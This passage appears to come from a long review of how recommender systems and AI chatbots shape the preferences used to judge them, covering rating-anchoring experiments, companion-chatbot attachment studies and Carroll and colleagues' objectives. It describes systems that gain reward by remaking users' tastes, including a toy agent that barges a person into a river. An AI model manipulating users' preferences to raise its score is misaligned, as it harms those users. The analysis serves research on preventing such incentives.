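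| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before, from a system described as being in early development | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

In the second experiment, a working recommender predicted how much each of 197 people would like a show they hadn't seen. The researchers showed each person the prediction unchanged, raised by 1.5 stars or lowered by 1.5 stars, or showed no prediction. Relative to the true prediction, ratings were about half a star higher among people who saw the raised number than among those who saw the lowered one. People who saw the unchanged prediction gave ratings no different from those of people who saw none.

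In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, with predictions that were up to 1.5 stars too high or too low. Each star of error moved a person's rating by 0.35 stars on average, although the effect varied widely between people and a few moved slightly the other way. The journal version of this research, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, also describes the effect as linear.

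An effect of this size makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a user would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the site shows her a prediction of 4. She gives it 3.35, so the site appears to be off by 0.65 stars when it is off by a whole star.

Adomavicius and colleagues ask how far repeated biased predictions could shift someone's ratings. If the effect stayed at 0.35, her ratings would not keep climbing. A site that treated her 3.35 as accurate and predicted 3.35 for an equally good film would get a rating of about 3.12, and the error would soon disappear. If the site deliberately added a star to its estimate every time, her ratings would eventually level off at about 3.54. But nobody in these experiments saw biased predictions for weeks, so the effect might grow as people came to trust the site, or vanish once they noticed the bias.

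### A changed preference or a changed report

If the displayed number changed how much people enjoyed the episode, it should have had more effect on those who saw it before watching. The effect was slightly larger for them, but not significantly so. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the number probably influences people while they are deciding on a rating. That is the most likely explanation, but with only about 29 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a third of a star, so the number may also have had some effect on enjoyment.

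The system described as in early development had no significant effect, so people were not simply drifting toward any number they saw. A viewer who is unsure what she thought of an episode may treat a trusted system's prediction as evidence. Her 3.5 is then sincere, but it reflects a new belief about the show, not a change in taste.

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* treats the effect as a distortion and explores ways to remove it, including an algorithm that adjusts the submitted ratings. This makes sense if the viewer already had an opinion and the number distorted it. But if she constructed her opinion when asked, as Slovic thinks people often do, there may be no undistorted rating to recover. The experiments ended soon after the rating. Researchers could have learned more by asking her again a month later without showing the number, or by checking whether people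 who saw "4.5" went on to watch more episodes.

Most video feeds never display a predicted rating, which limits how far these results apply to them. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2021) reports three more experiments, this time with plain lists of recommended items. The lists did not discernibly bias people's ratings, but adding numerical ratings to them did. Putting a video at the top of a feed therefore probably doesn't inflate its rating in this way. A survey that collects scores without suggesting one, like Meta's on Reels, should also avoid this bias, although its results may still reflect slower effects of what the feed has been showing.

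### Prices and purchases

Naming a price takes more commitment than giving a star rating, but recommendations can influence the prices people name as well. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* describes three experiments in which people saw recommendations for digital songs and decided what they would pay. In the first, even randomly assigned recommendations affected the prices. Each extra star raised the price people offered by 10–15%, according to the Carlson School's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015).

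Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) found almost the opposite when they studied what people buy. In *Songs of a Future Past*, they gave 1,107 people, nearly all university students, enough money to buy two of ten songs, American hits from 1968 that hardly any of them knew. Some participants saw star ratings, some saw download counts, and some got a personalized suggestion after choosing their first song. None of this had any real effect on which songs sold, although people listened to more songs when they could see signs of what others had chosen.

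The two results are compatible, since someone might offer 10% more for a highly rated song and still prefer the same two songs out of ten. The buyers also had plenty of time to find out what they liked, as they spent an average of almost 17 minutes on a few songs.

A song's position on the screen affected its sales, and sales became more unequal when Antenore and colleagues put the songs in a scrolling list, with the most popular at the top and only three visible at once. They think people rely on mental shortcuts when exploring takes more effort. A feed is much closer to this scrolling list, so order may strongly affect what people choose there, even if it doesn't affect their opinions of the songs.

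### Repetition and liking

A feed can also influence people simply by showing them more of an item, without telling them what anyone thinks of it. This effect is called mere exposure, and it is one of three that Curmei and colleagues model. They introduce it with the story of a person who attended a course at Oregon State University in 1968 completely covered by a black bag. The other students were hostile at first and later became friendly. The story is weak evidence by itself, since the students may have been getting to know the person. But Curmei and colleagues also cite a review of about 200 studies from the following three decades, and they regard the effect as well established.

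Much of that research used stimuli with no meaning for the participants, such as Japanese characters shown to people who cannot read Japanese. This ensures that nobody has a previous opinion, but it makes the stimuli very unlike videos. Advertising research uses stimuli that are closer to videos. In one experiment, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products in different proportions, and each extra exposure raised their rating of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03. The effect has to level off, because at 0.2 points an exposure, thirty exposures would take a rating from the bottom of the scale to the top.

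A 2017 meta-analysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues found that liking tends to rise over the early exposures and then fall as exposure continues. Enjoyment can also fade quickly. In one experiment described by Curmei and colleagues, happiness with a song dropped by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. In another, people saw paintings for three periods of 15 seconds, and their happiness with the paintings fell by about 12 points.

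Feeds do contain songs and pictures, but the experiments used short exposures and repeated the same item, whereas a cooking fan's feed shows a different cooking video each time and lets him skip it. The experiments therefore cannot establish whether a year of cooking videos makes the next one more or less appealing. Either is plausible, and either would change the answers to a satisfaction survey even if the quality of the videos stayed the same. If scores fell between March and June, a company would not know whether it had made the feed worse or its users had temporarily tired of cooking videos.

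### Liking it less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction wanting may increase while liking declines. If a feed had this effect, users would rate it lower but keep coming back.

The best recent evidence that wanting and liking can diverge comes from AI companions. Developers often train chatbots on people's approval of single conversations, much as a recommender learns from responses to single items. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to act like someone seeking friendship. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user.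 The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and had them talk to it for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because engagement ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the relationship-avoiding ones. At that rate, the difference would have disappeared after about two more weeks. Helpfulness ratings for the two kinds hardly differed at any stage.

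Attachment, by contrast, increased. People reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and this sadness rose over the month with every version, but faster with the relationship-seeking ones. At the end, people who had used those versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100 after adjusting for their answers at the start. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had just one conversation, and the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later.

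The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference in what people wanted is good evidence that repeated use changed a stated preference. Changed beliefs may explain part of that difference. People who used the relationship-seeking versions came to see the AI as more of a friend and became somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their own answers changed, and 23.0% grew sadder at parting while liking the AI less. That figure alone is weak evidence, because about a quarter of people would fall into this group if both trends were random noise. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about personal and emotional subjects,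 there was one additional person for every 11.

This may not be addiction. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot, and it is normal to be sad when something ends. The researchers also set how often people talked to it, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would have chosen to talk to it more while enjoying it less.

Even so, the choice of survey question matters a lot. A company that chose between versions after one conversation would overestimate how much people would like the friendly versions a month later. If it asked how likely people were to come back, as Bakhshi and colleagues recommend for video feeds, it could mistake growing attachment for growing satisfaction.

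People's ratings of their conversations can also diverge from their ratings of their lives, as a French experiment shows. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik randomly assigned some of their 12,365 participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. Compared with people who carried on as usual, they became lonelier and less satisfied with life. Yet they rated their chats as enjoyable, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. A system that used ratings of each chat as its target could therefore score well with people who report that their lives are getting worse.

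Kirk and colleagues found no such harm from friendliness itself, but they compared one chatbot with another, whereas Fréget and colleagues compared people who had talked to a chatbot every day with people who mostly had not.

### What Facebook is worth after a month away

If a month of use can increase wanting, a month without use might reduce it. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Afterward, these people used Facebook less than the control group did and valued access to it less.

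A company that asked users what Facebook was worth to them would therefore get a lower answer from those who had just spent a month away from it. That answer may be better informed, because these users know what life is like both with and without Facebook, and they may have found that they did not miss it much. But they may also have lost the habit of using it, or lost touch with groups that had made it worth visiting, in which case the lower value would reflect changes the break had caused.

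The experiment cannot show how much of the change recommendations caused. Deactivation took away friends' posts, groups, event invitations and advertisements along with the ranking. To isolate the ranking, researchers would have to leave people on the platform, replace only the recommender for several weeks, and then ask how much money they would accept to give up the service.

### Considered judgments

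Reflective preferences are the most promising candidates for a target that the feed does not shape. When the gossip viewer tells a friend that she wants fewer gossip clips, she is thinking about her sleep and work as well as the last video she saw. Her concerns about sleep and work existed before the feed and may keep her judgment steady when her clicks and ratings change.

On the other hand, people's considered judgments draw on what they have seen. Barua and colleagues illustrate Compass with an imaginary user called Alice, who asks for more scientific fun facts. When a video about human culture comes up, Compass asks whether she wants more like it, and she says yes. Later she reads a summary of what she has been watching and adds history. This could be a good way for her to find out what she wants. But if the video had been about celebrity scientists, she might have formed a different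 considered preference and endorsed it just as sincerely.

Compass users revised their preferences often during the trial, but the number of revisions does not show how stable those preferences were. A user might edit an instruction because the software misinterpreted it, because she had never thought about the subject, or because she had changed her mind. Only the last would be a change in reflective preference, and the trial was not designed to count it separately. *PILOT* (2025), a study of tools that let people design their own feeds, rules out any conclusions about preference drift because participants used the tools so briefly.

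The closest evidence comes from the X experiment, in which seven weeks of the algorithmic feed changed which policy issues people wanted to prioritize. Many people have thought about these issues for years, so even judgments about important matters can shift with the feed. But a survey answer about immigration or crime may take only a few seconds, and the researchers did not ask people to deliberate before answering or ask what they wanted from X.

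No published experiment appears to have tested whether people's considered judgments about their feeds stay the same after weeks of seeing different content. Researchers could test this by leading people through a careful discussion of what they want from a feed, having them judge a fixed set of videos in light of it, and then randomly assigning them to different feeds for two months. Afterwards, everyone would repeat the discussion and judge the same videos again.

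The discussion might itself change how people answer. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) includes a check for this. Researchers interviewed some participants about what they wanted to see, while others wrote their own specifications, and both groups rated posts from the same baseline feed. Comparing the two groups' ratings can show whether an interview changes how people use the rating scale. A longer experiment would need a comparison group that skipped the first discussion.

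If the judgments differed between feeds after the two months, the feeds would have changed them, but the researchers would still have to find out whether people had learned something, changed their values or lost patience with a topic. If the judgments did not differ, they would be a steadier target than clicks, although the feeds people had used for years before the experiment could still have shaped those judgments a good deal.

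## Whether a preference the system shapes can judge the system

Suppose someone ran the long experiment on considered judgments and found that two months of different feeds left people with different views of what a feed should contain. Even if those views were all sincere, well informed and carefully measured, the company wouldn't know which feed to keep, because each group would be judging with preferences its own feed had helped form.

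### The argument

The case against relying on preferences alone goes like this:

1. A preference target scores a system by how well it suits its users' preferences.
2. Those preferences depend partly on the system.
3. A score that depends on the thing it scores cannot distinguish serving users from remaking them.
4. So no preference target is enough by itself to judge the system.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and it covers clicks, ratings and considered judgments. It doesn't specify whether the preferences that count are those users have today, had last January, or will have next year. That matters for premise 2, because nothing a system does from now on can change what its users wanted last January. A company could also score its system on something other than preferences, such as how well people sleep, but it would then have to justify that choice to users who would rather stay up.

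The evidence for premise 2 is strong for behavior, weaker for stated preferences and missing for considered judgments about feeds. The premise requires only that the system have some influence on preferences, but the argument's practical importance depends on how much influence it has.

Premise 3 is too strong, as an example with two feeds shows.

### Two feeds

A platform randomly assigns each user feed A or feed B. After a year, it lets everyone try the other feed for a week, then asks them to rate both out of 10.

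| | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| People who had A for a year | 8 | 5 |
| People who had B for a year | 5 | 8 |

Each group rates its own feed 3 points higher than the other. The groups wanted much the same things at the start, so a year on different feeds must have caused the gap. Pooling the answers doesn't help, because the higher average goes to whichever feed the company happened to give to more people. If 70% of users had A, the averages are 7.1 for A and 5.9 for B, and if 70% had B, the averages swap.

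An ordinary satisfaction survey would miss this disagreement because people rate only the feed they have. Here both feeds would score 8. If B's users rated B at 9, B would rank higher, although A's users would still rather keep A.

Now suppose that B's users had answered differently:

| | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| People who had A for a year | 8 | 5 |
| People who had B for a year | 7 | 6 |

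The year still affected people's preferences, since A's users prefer A by 3 points and B's users prefer it by only 1. But both groups prefer A, so the company gets the same answer from each. Dependence on the system therefore does harm only when it causes *reversal*, meaning that a different feed would have led the same people to rank the feeds in a different order.

Even the agreement in the second table covers only the feeds compared. A third feed might have produced people who prefer B.

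An option can also make people prefer the alternative. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and prefer being married if she doesn't. Two feeds would be like this if each one bored its users, so that A's users rated A at 5 and B at 8, while B's users rated B at 5 and A at 8. A company that followed its surveys would keep moving users back and forth between the feeds.

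Bykvist argues that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what you ought to do for your own sake. By that rule, the platform should ignore what A's users think of B and compare only A's score among A's users with B's score among B's users. The scores tie at 8 in the first table and at 5 when the feeds bore people. When there is no tie, the rule favors the feed whose own users rate it higher, but those users may simply have become more generous raters.

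### Normative ambiguity

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by all the preferences that the user could come to have. To check, take each set of preferences θ that some policy could produce, and list the policies that would be best if θ judged every step from beginning to end. The situation is ambiguous if

best(θ₁) ∩ best(θ₂) ∩ … = ∅

which means that no policy appears on every list. In the first table, always showing A is best by the preferences of A's users and always showing B is best by those of B's users, so the situation is ambiguous. In the second table, always showing A is best by both, so it is not.

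We can repair the argument by changing premise 3 to say that in a normatively ambiguous situation, preferences cannot settle which policy is best without a rule for choosing among those preferences. The conclusion then applies only to ambiguous situations. Those may still be most situations, because the definition of ambiguity counts every preference that any policy could produce. If some bizarre feed could turn people against A, the situation is ambiguous even if nobody would ever build that feed.

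Carroll and colleagues show that it is hard to write a formula for which preferences to disqualify, even though most people would naturally discount the wants that Bob acquires from a run of conspiracy videos. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she wants to be left alone. A nudge energizes her and makes her want more nudges, but if they stop, she becomes tired again.

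Diana's preferences have the same numbers as Bob's. Yet someone might reasonably side with the energetic Diana and with the original Bob. If both judgments are right, any rule that uses only the numbers must get one case wrong.

Better questions might reveal a difference that isn't in the numbers, but Bob the conspiracy theorist could answer every question with as much conviction as Diana. To tell them apart, a designer would need to know more than how strongly each of them holds their preferences.

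### Creating a want and then satisfying it

A company might reply that reversal is harmless. In the first table, users end up rating their feed 8 whichever one they get, so perhaps the company benefits them by giving them new wants and then satisfying them.

Suppose an app shows marble races to a man who has never thought about them. He comes to want one every night, and the app provides it. The philosopher Christoph Fehige would say the man is no better off than if he had never had this want. In Fehige's view, called *antifrustrationism*, a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied one is no better than none at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

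Suppose the app gives the man 100 new wants of equal strength and satisfies 95 of them. Someone who counts satisfactions and subtracts frustrations gets 90. Fehige would count only the 5 frustrations, so in his view the man would have been better off without the new wants.

Promises work in a similar way. We should keep the promises we make, but we have no reason to make extra promises just so that we can keep them. The philosopher Johann Frick uses this comparison to defend a related view about creating people, which *Against Conditional Beneficence* opposes. On Frick's view, our reasons are conditional: if a person exists, her life should go well. Because "if p, then q" is logically equivalent to "not both p and not-q", we can meet the condition either by giving her a good life or by not creating her. The post stresses that such an account is purely negative, since it gives us reasons to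 avoid bad lives but none to want good ones for their own sake. Fehige's view similarly implies that having many wants and satisfying them all is no better than having none.

Others think that satisfying a desire is good in itself. On this view, the marble-racing fan gains something each night. Heathwood (2022) starts from this view in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* and asks what the corresponding bad would be. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists eight published critiques of Fehige, so his position is far from settled.

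The two sides may disagree less about feeds than they seem to. A woman who learns to love opera through a feed probably already wanted to enjoy her evenings, and Fehige can credit the feed with satisfying that older want. They still disagree about new wants that serve nothing the person cared about before. Fehige's answer is plausible for marble racing if the man was content without it and enjoys his evenings no more than before, but it is harder to accept if someone finds the great interest of their life.

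Neither view gives a safe target. A system that scores points for satisfied wants can gain by creating wants that are easy to satisfy. If it only loses points for frustrated wants, it can avoid losing them by getting rid of wants that are hard to satisfy, since a want the user no longer has can't be frustrated.

### Eight rules for choosing which preferences count

If preferences alone are not enough to evaluate the system, a designer has to add a rule for which preferences to use in evaluating each moment. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. The baseline in this table is how the user's preferences would develop without the system.

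| Objective | What the system maximizes | Rationale | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The sum of all moments, each judged by the user's preferences at that moment | Only the person living through a moment should judge it | The system gains by turning users into people who give higher scores |
| Final | The sum of all moments, judged by the preferences the user ends up with | People often judge best in hindsight | Any change is acceptable if the user approves in the end |
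| Initial | The sum of all moments, judged by the preferences the user started with | Changing the user's preferences should bring no reward | It can hold users to old preferences or lead them into lives they come to hate |
| Natural-shift | The sum of all moments, each judged by the baseline preferences for that moment | People change anyway, and the system should allow for that | It gives no credit for improving on the baseline, and can still reward unwanted influence |
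| Constrained real-time | The real-time sum, but only using policies that keep preferences on the baseline | With influence ruled out, the system can safely serve current wants | It may leave the system little to do |
| Myopic | The next moment only, judged by current preferences | A system that ignores the future cannot profit from changing it | It can reward clickbait, and the system is less capable |
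| Privileged | The sum of all moments, judged by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | If we know which preferences are right, we should use them | Someone has to choose them, and serving them can still change the user |
| Unambiguous improvement | No single sum: the system must do at least as well as inaction by every preference the user could have | No version of the user should be worse off because the system exists | It may permit only inaction |

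The initial objective seems the obvious alternative to adding up clicks as they occur, because it uses preferences the system can no longer affect.

The best-known problem with judging a recommender system by its user's initial preferences is lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system measures his preferences, the system scores highest by keeping him one, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Measuring his preferences again each year may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will sincerely give the same answers.

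More surprisingly, optimizing the initial objective can also change the preferences it is meant to protect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life, and by his new preferences each further step of it is worth −10. An assistant optimizing the initial objective would still make him a poet and keep encouraging him, because his original self would have wanted that.

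The same could happen on a video app. Suppose a woman asks in January for demanding documentaries about politics, and by March she dreads opening the app. If the system scores each evening by her January answer, nothing in the score would lead it to stop recommending them. This is the opposite of lock-in, because her preferences have changed a great deal, but it has the same cause, which is that the system gives her no way to overrule her earlier answer.

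We can compare what each objective recommends for Bob, Diana and the poet, assuming each person starts with their original preferences and the system plans several steps ahead where the objective allows it. We leave out the privileged objective because its recommendations depend on which preferences the designer picks.

| Objective | Bob | The poet | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
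| Final | Convert him | Encourage him | Nudge her |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Leave her alone |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Leave her alone |
| Unambiguous improvement | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

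Carroll and colleagues think the system should leave Bob and the poet alone. The real-time objective gets the poet right and Bob wrong, while the initial objective does the reverse. Only the constrained real-time and unambiguous improvement objectives get both right, because they recommend inaction in all three cases. Carroll and colleagues consider it roughly acceptable to leave Diana alone and are unsure about nudging her. If a good trainer should nudge her, no objective in this table handles all three people correctly.

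### When every possible self has a veto

Unambiguous improvement is the most cautious of the eight objectives. A policy passes if, for every set of preferences θ that the user could come to have,

total by θ with the policy ≥ total by θ with inaction

The designer then chooses a policy from those that pass, avoiding any policy if another is better by one set of preferences and no worse by the others. Nobody has to decide whether a total of 8 means the same for one self as for another, because each self compares only its own totals.

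The objective sometimes permits action. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. But all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

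This permission can easily disappear, as the two feeds show. Suppose inaction means a plain chronological feed, and people who have used only that feed would welcome either A or B. If A's users and B's users both rate the chronological feed at 4, the platform may use either A or B, because each group gives the other's feed a 5. If both groups rate the chronological feed at 6, the platform may use neither, because each group then rates the other's feed below the chronological one. This is so even though each feed would end up with users who rate it 8.

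The more possible selves a designer counts, the harder it is to find a policy acceptable to all of them. A designer could leave out the strangest ones, but would then be deciding whose preferences matter, which the objective was supposed to avoid. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no policy is acceptable, the company should ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is sensible for a system that would turn people into conspiracy theorists, but less so for a video feed that some possible version of each user would dislike.

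### Weighing past, present and future selves

Unambiguous improvement can also be too lenient, as a debate about government nudges shows. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that steering people's choices is legitimate if those people would later judge, with good information and time to reflect, that they were better off. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a problem that L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised. People may approve of a nudge only because it changed what they value, and the final objective has the same flaw.

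Pettigrew argues that asking people what they prefer both before and after doesn't work either. His example is someone deciding whether to adopt a child. Beforehand, he values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120, and he will keep those values if he doesn't adopt. If he does adopt, he will value them at 12 and 8. He prefers being a parent at every point, whatever he chooses. But adopting would leave him with a life he values at 12, when he could have had one he would have valued at 120. Pettigrew concludes that it would be wrong to nudge him toward adoption.

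Unambiguous improvement would permit that nudge, because every possible self prefers the result to inaction. A feed could have the same effect if it made people dissatisfied with everything, including life without the feed.

Pettigrew had spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child himself. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, proposes that someone facing such a choice should think of himself as a group of selves with different values. The self that is deciding acts on behalf of the whole group, and takes a weighted average:

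value of an outcome = w × value to the present self + (1 − w) × value to the future self

The future self is the one who would exist in that outcome. The full theory also includes past selves. If the man gives his present self three-quarters of the weight, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and not adopting is worth 120. Pettigrew's test permits a nudge only if these averages are higher with it than without it, both before and after the nudge, so this nudge fails.

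In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) also rejects three other solutions. The first is that a person's basic values never change, much as Stigler and Becker said of tastes. The second relies on how much people value having certain values, and the third assumes that one set of values is the true one.

The weights are partly up to the person. In Pettigrew's view, we should normally give every self some weight, and more to the selves the decision will affect most. We may give less to future selves in whom we don't recognize ourselves, and none to a self whose values we find morally abhorrent.

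This approach allows trade-offs that a veto would block, and it explains why the unhappy parent should not adopt. But as a recommender's target, it would still reward changing users. Suppose a new user expects to rate A at 7 and B at 6. A year of A would lead her to rate it 8, and a year of B would lead her to rate it 10. If she gives her present self three-quarters of the weight, A wins by 7.25 to 7. If she gives both selves equal weight, B wins by 8 to 7.5. B wins whenever her present self gets less than two-thirds of the weight. Even at three-quarters, each point a feed adds to her later rating raises the weighted score by a quarter of a point, so the recommender still has an incentive to make her more enthusiastic, though a smaller one than under the final objective.

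A very enthusiastic future self can also outweigh strong reluctance now. Pettigrew describes another man, who values life without children at 12 and life as a parent at 8, but who would value being a parent at 128 if he adopted. Pettigrew first presents a case like this as one where a nudge seems wrong. Yet with the same weights, adopting is worth 38 and not adopting is worth 12, so his test permits the nudge. The test would still permit it unless the man gave his present self at least about 97% of the weight.

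Whether these results are acceptable depends on whether we can compare one self's scores with another's. Carroll and colleagues try not to assume that we can. In their example, a woman always prefers to be left alone but gives everything higher scores once the system has influenced her. They think the system should leave her alone because all her selves prefer that. With equal weights, Pettigrew's average comes to 10 for influencing her and 5 for leaving her alone, so it favors influencing her. If her higher scores mean that her life has become much better, that supports Pettigrew's answer. If she has only become a more generous rater, the average favors influencing her only because she uses the scale differently. Recommenders can't easily distinguish these cases.

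A platform would also have to find out the weights. Pettigrew suggests looking at what people say about their future selves, what they have chosen in the past, and what other people say and choose. But the feed has influenced much of that evidence. Some people have also never set any weights. The gossip viewer may never have asked herself how much the person she will be next year should count when she chooses what to watch tonight. Carroll and colleagues warn that even if the weights are known, someone who reassesses them at every decision may keep abandoning her plans.

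### What recommender research assumes about welfare

All these proposals assume that satisfying the right preferences makes people better off. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that recommender research has never properly defended this assumption. The usual account is that a system estimates what its users prefer and then recommends items that are good for them. It implies that recommenders are morally justified because they improve people's welfare by satisfying their preferences. To support this account, researchers need to explain how choices relate to preferences and how preferences relate to welfare. According to Khosrowi and Beck, most of them instead refer vaguely to old economic theories that decades of work in behavioral science and philosophy have contradicted.

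Their criticism applies to a system that treats a click as a preference and a satisfied preference as a benefit. It also partly applies to the eight objectives. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer about how that person currently evaluates events, biases included. This is reasonable for studying incentives, but it gives no reason to think that a higher total reward means a better life.

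A better theory of welfare would resolve some reversals. On one popular view, welfare depends on what people would prefer if they were well informed. Suppose A's users rate B at 5 only because they wrongly believe it is full of advertisements, and would rate it 9 if they knew it wasn't. Both groups would then prefer B, and the reversal would disappear. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, answers several objections to such theories, including that reconstructing informed preferences isn't feasible and that the theories assume a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. But even if Fumagalli is right, information won't settle every case. Two groups, one given a year of jazz and the other a year of folk music, could be equally well informed and still prefer different feeds.

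Another approach is to recommend less when the benefit is doubtful. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) considers systems that suggest places to go. Two people who visit the same places may disagree about how much travel a good afternoon is worth, so a suggestion based on their similar behavior could suit one and not the other. The paper proposes that when a suggestion may well leave someone worse off on balance, the system should offer a safer one or make no suggestion and let the person choose.

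Making no recommendation is reasonable when someone is planning an afternoon and can decide where to go without advice. It is harder in a video feed, because something has to appear at the top of the screen.

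## Comparing users with what they would have wanted without the system

One way to judge a feed is by preferences it did not influence. If the gossip viewer's feed scored points only for clips she would have wanted had she never used it, giving her new tastes would not raise its score. Nobody can observe what she would have wanted without the feed, so researchers have proposed several substitutes.

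### Rewarding clicks from a frozen model

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. They prove that a diagram allows for an incentive to control something only if it has a path of arrows from the system's decision, through that thing, to the system's reward. A recommender rewarded for clicks has such a path, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that finding a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

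Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, so that changing a user's tastes doesn't raise the system's reward. The company trains a separate model of what each user likes and then freezes it. Suppose the model learned in January that the gossip viewer clicks on 30% of gossip clips and 20% of cooking clips. A gossip clip then earns the system a reward of 0.3 whatever happens to her tastes, so a clip that doubled her appetite for gossip would earn no more than any other gossip clip.

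This comparison works only if the model predicts what users would do if the system hadn't influenced them. Suppose people click on a conspiracy video 5% of the time when they see it alone and 40% of the time after a run of similar videos. If the old feed showed it equally often in both ways, the average click rate in the logs is 22.5%. A model trained on that average would rank the video above a cooking video that gets 15% either way, although someone who had seen no conspiracy videos would be more likely to click on the cooking video. *Discovering Agents* (2022) raises a related problem with training models on past clicks, the usual method. The logs, and therefore the predictions, depend on how people react to recommendations, so the system's choices can still depend on its power to influence people.

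Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting the clicks each post would get if the system showed it on its own. An earlier version of the proposal, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), mentions learning the model for these predictions by showing each user only one post. That would keep the effects of earlier posts out of the data but reveal very little about any particular user.

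Even a clean model can cause lock-in, because the January model would still give the system 0.3 for every gossip clip after the viewer had lost interest in gossip.

### Responding to a preference without using it

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) want a system that adapts when people change but does not gain by changing them. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. A person's political beliefs are an example.

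They illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can barge them into a river. An ordinary reward maximizer barges the person aside and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward for each action as if the person stayed put. In that calculation barging achieves nothing, so the agent takes the long path. But if the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the agent starts from that fact and takes the short path. (A decent agent would help them out, but the example is only about incentives.)

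In general, a *path-specific objective* scores an action a by

U(a, Z₀)

where U is the reward and Z₀ is how the delicate things would develop if the system took some default action instead of a. An ordinary objective would use the way they develop after a itself.

For a recommender, the user's preferences are the delicate things. If the gossip viewer loses interest in gossip, the system can show her less of it. But when choosing whether to show her ten conspiracy videos, it cannot count the extra clicks it would get if the videos turned her into a conspiracy theorist. The designer has to choose a default for how preferences develop. The simplest default is that they stay as they are, and the frozen model is a special case of this. Farquhar and colleagues consider it more principled to simulate how preferences would develop under a policy the designer trusts.

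The system can still make use of changes it causes by accident. In one version of the example, the agent acts at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by mistake and then takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues say that we often want this behavior. In a feed, though, the same behavior allows the unplanned drift that fills the cooking viewer's screen with cooking.

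"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" tests such objectives in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, with ten types of reader and ten types of article, and averages the results of 100 runs. The objectives slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeat each reader's favorite topics.

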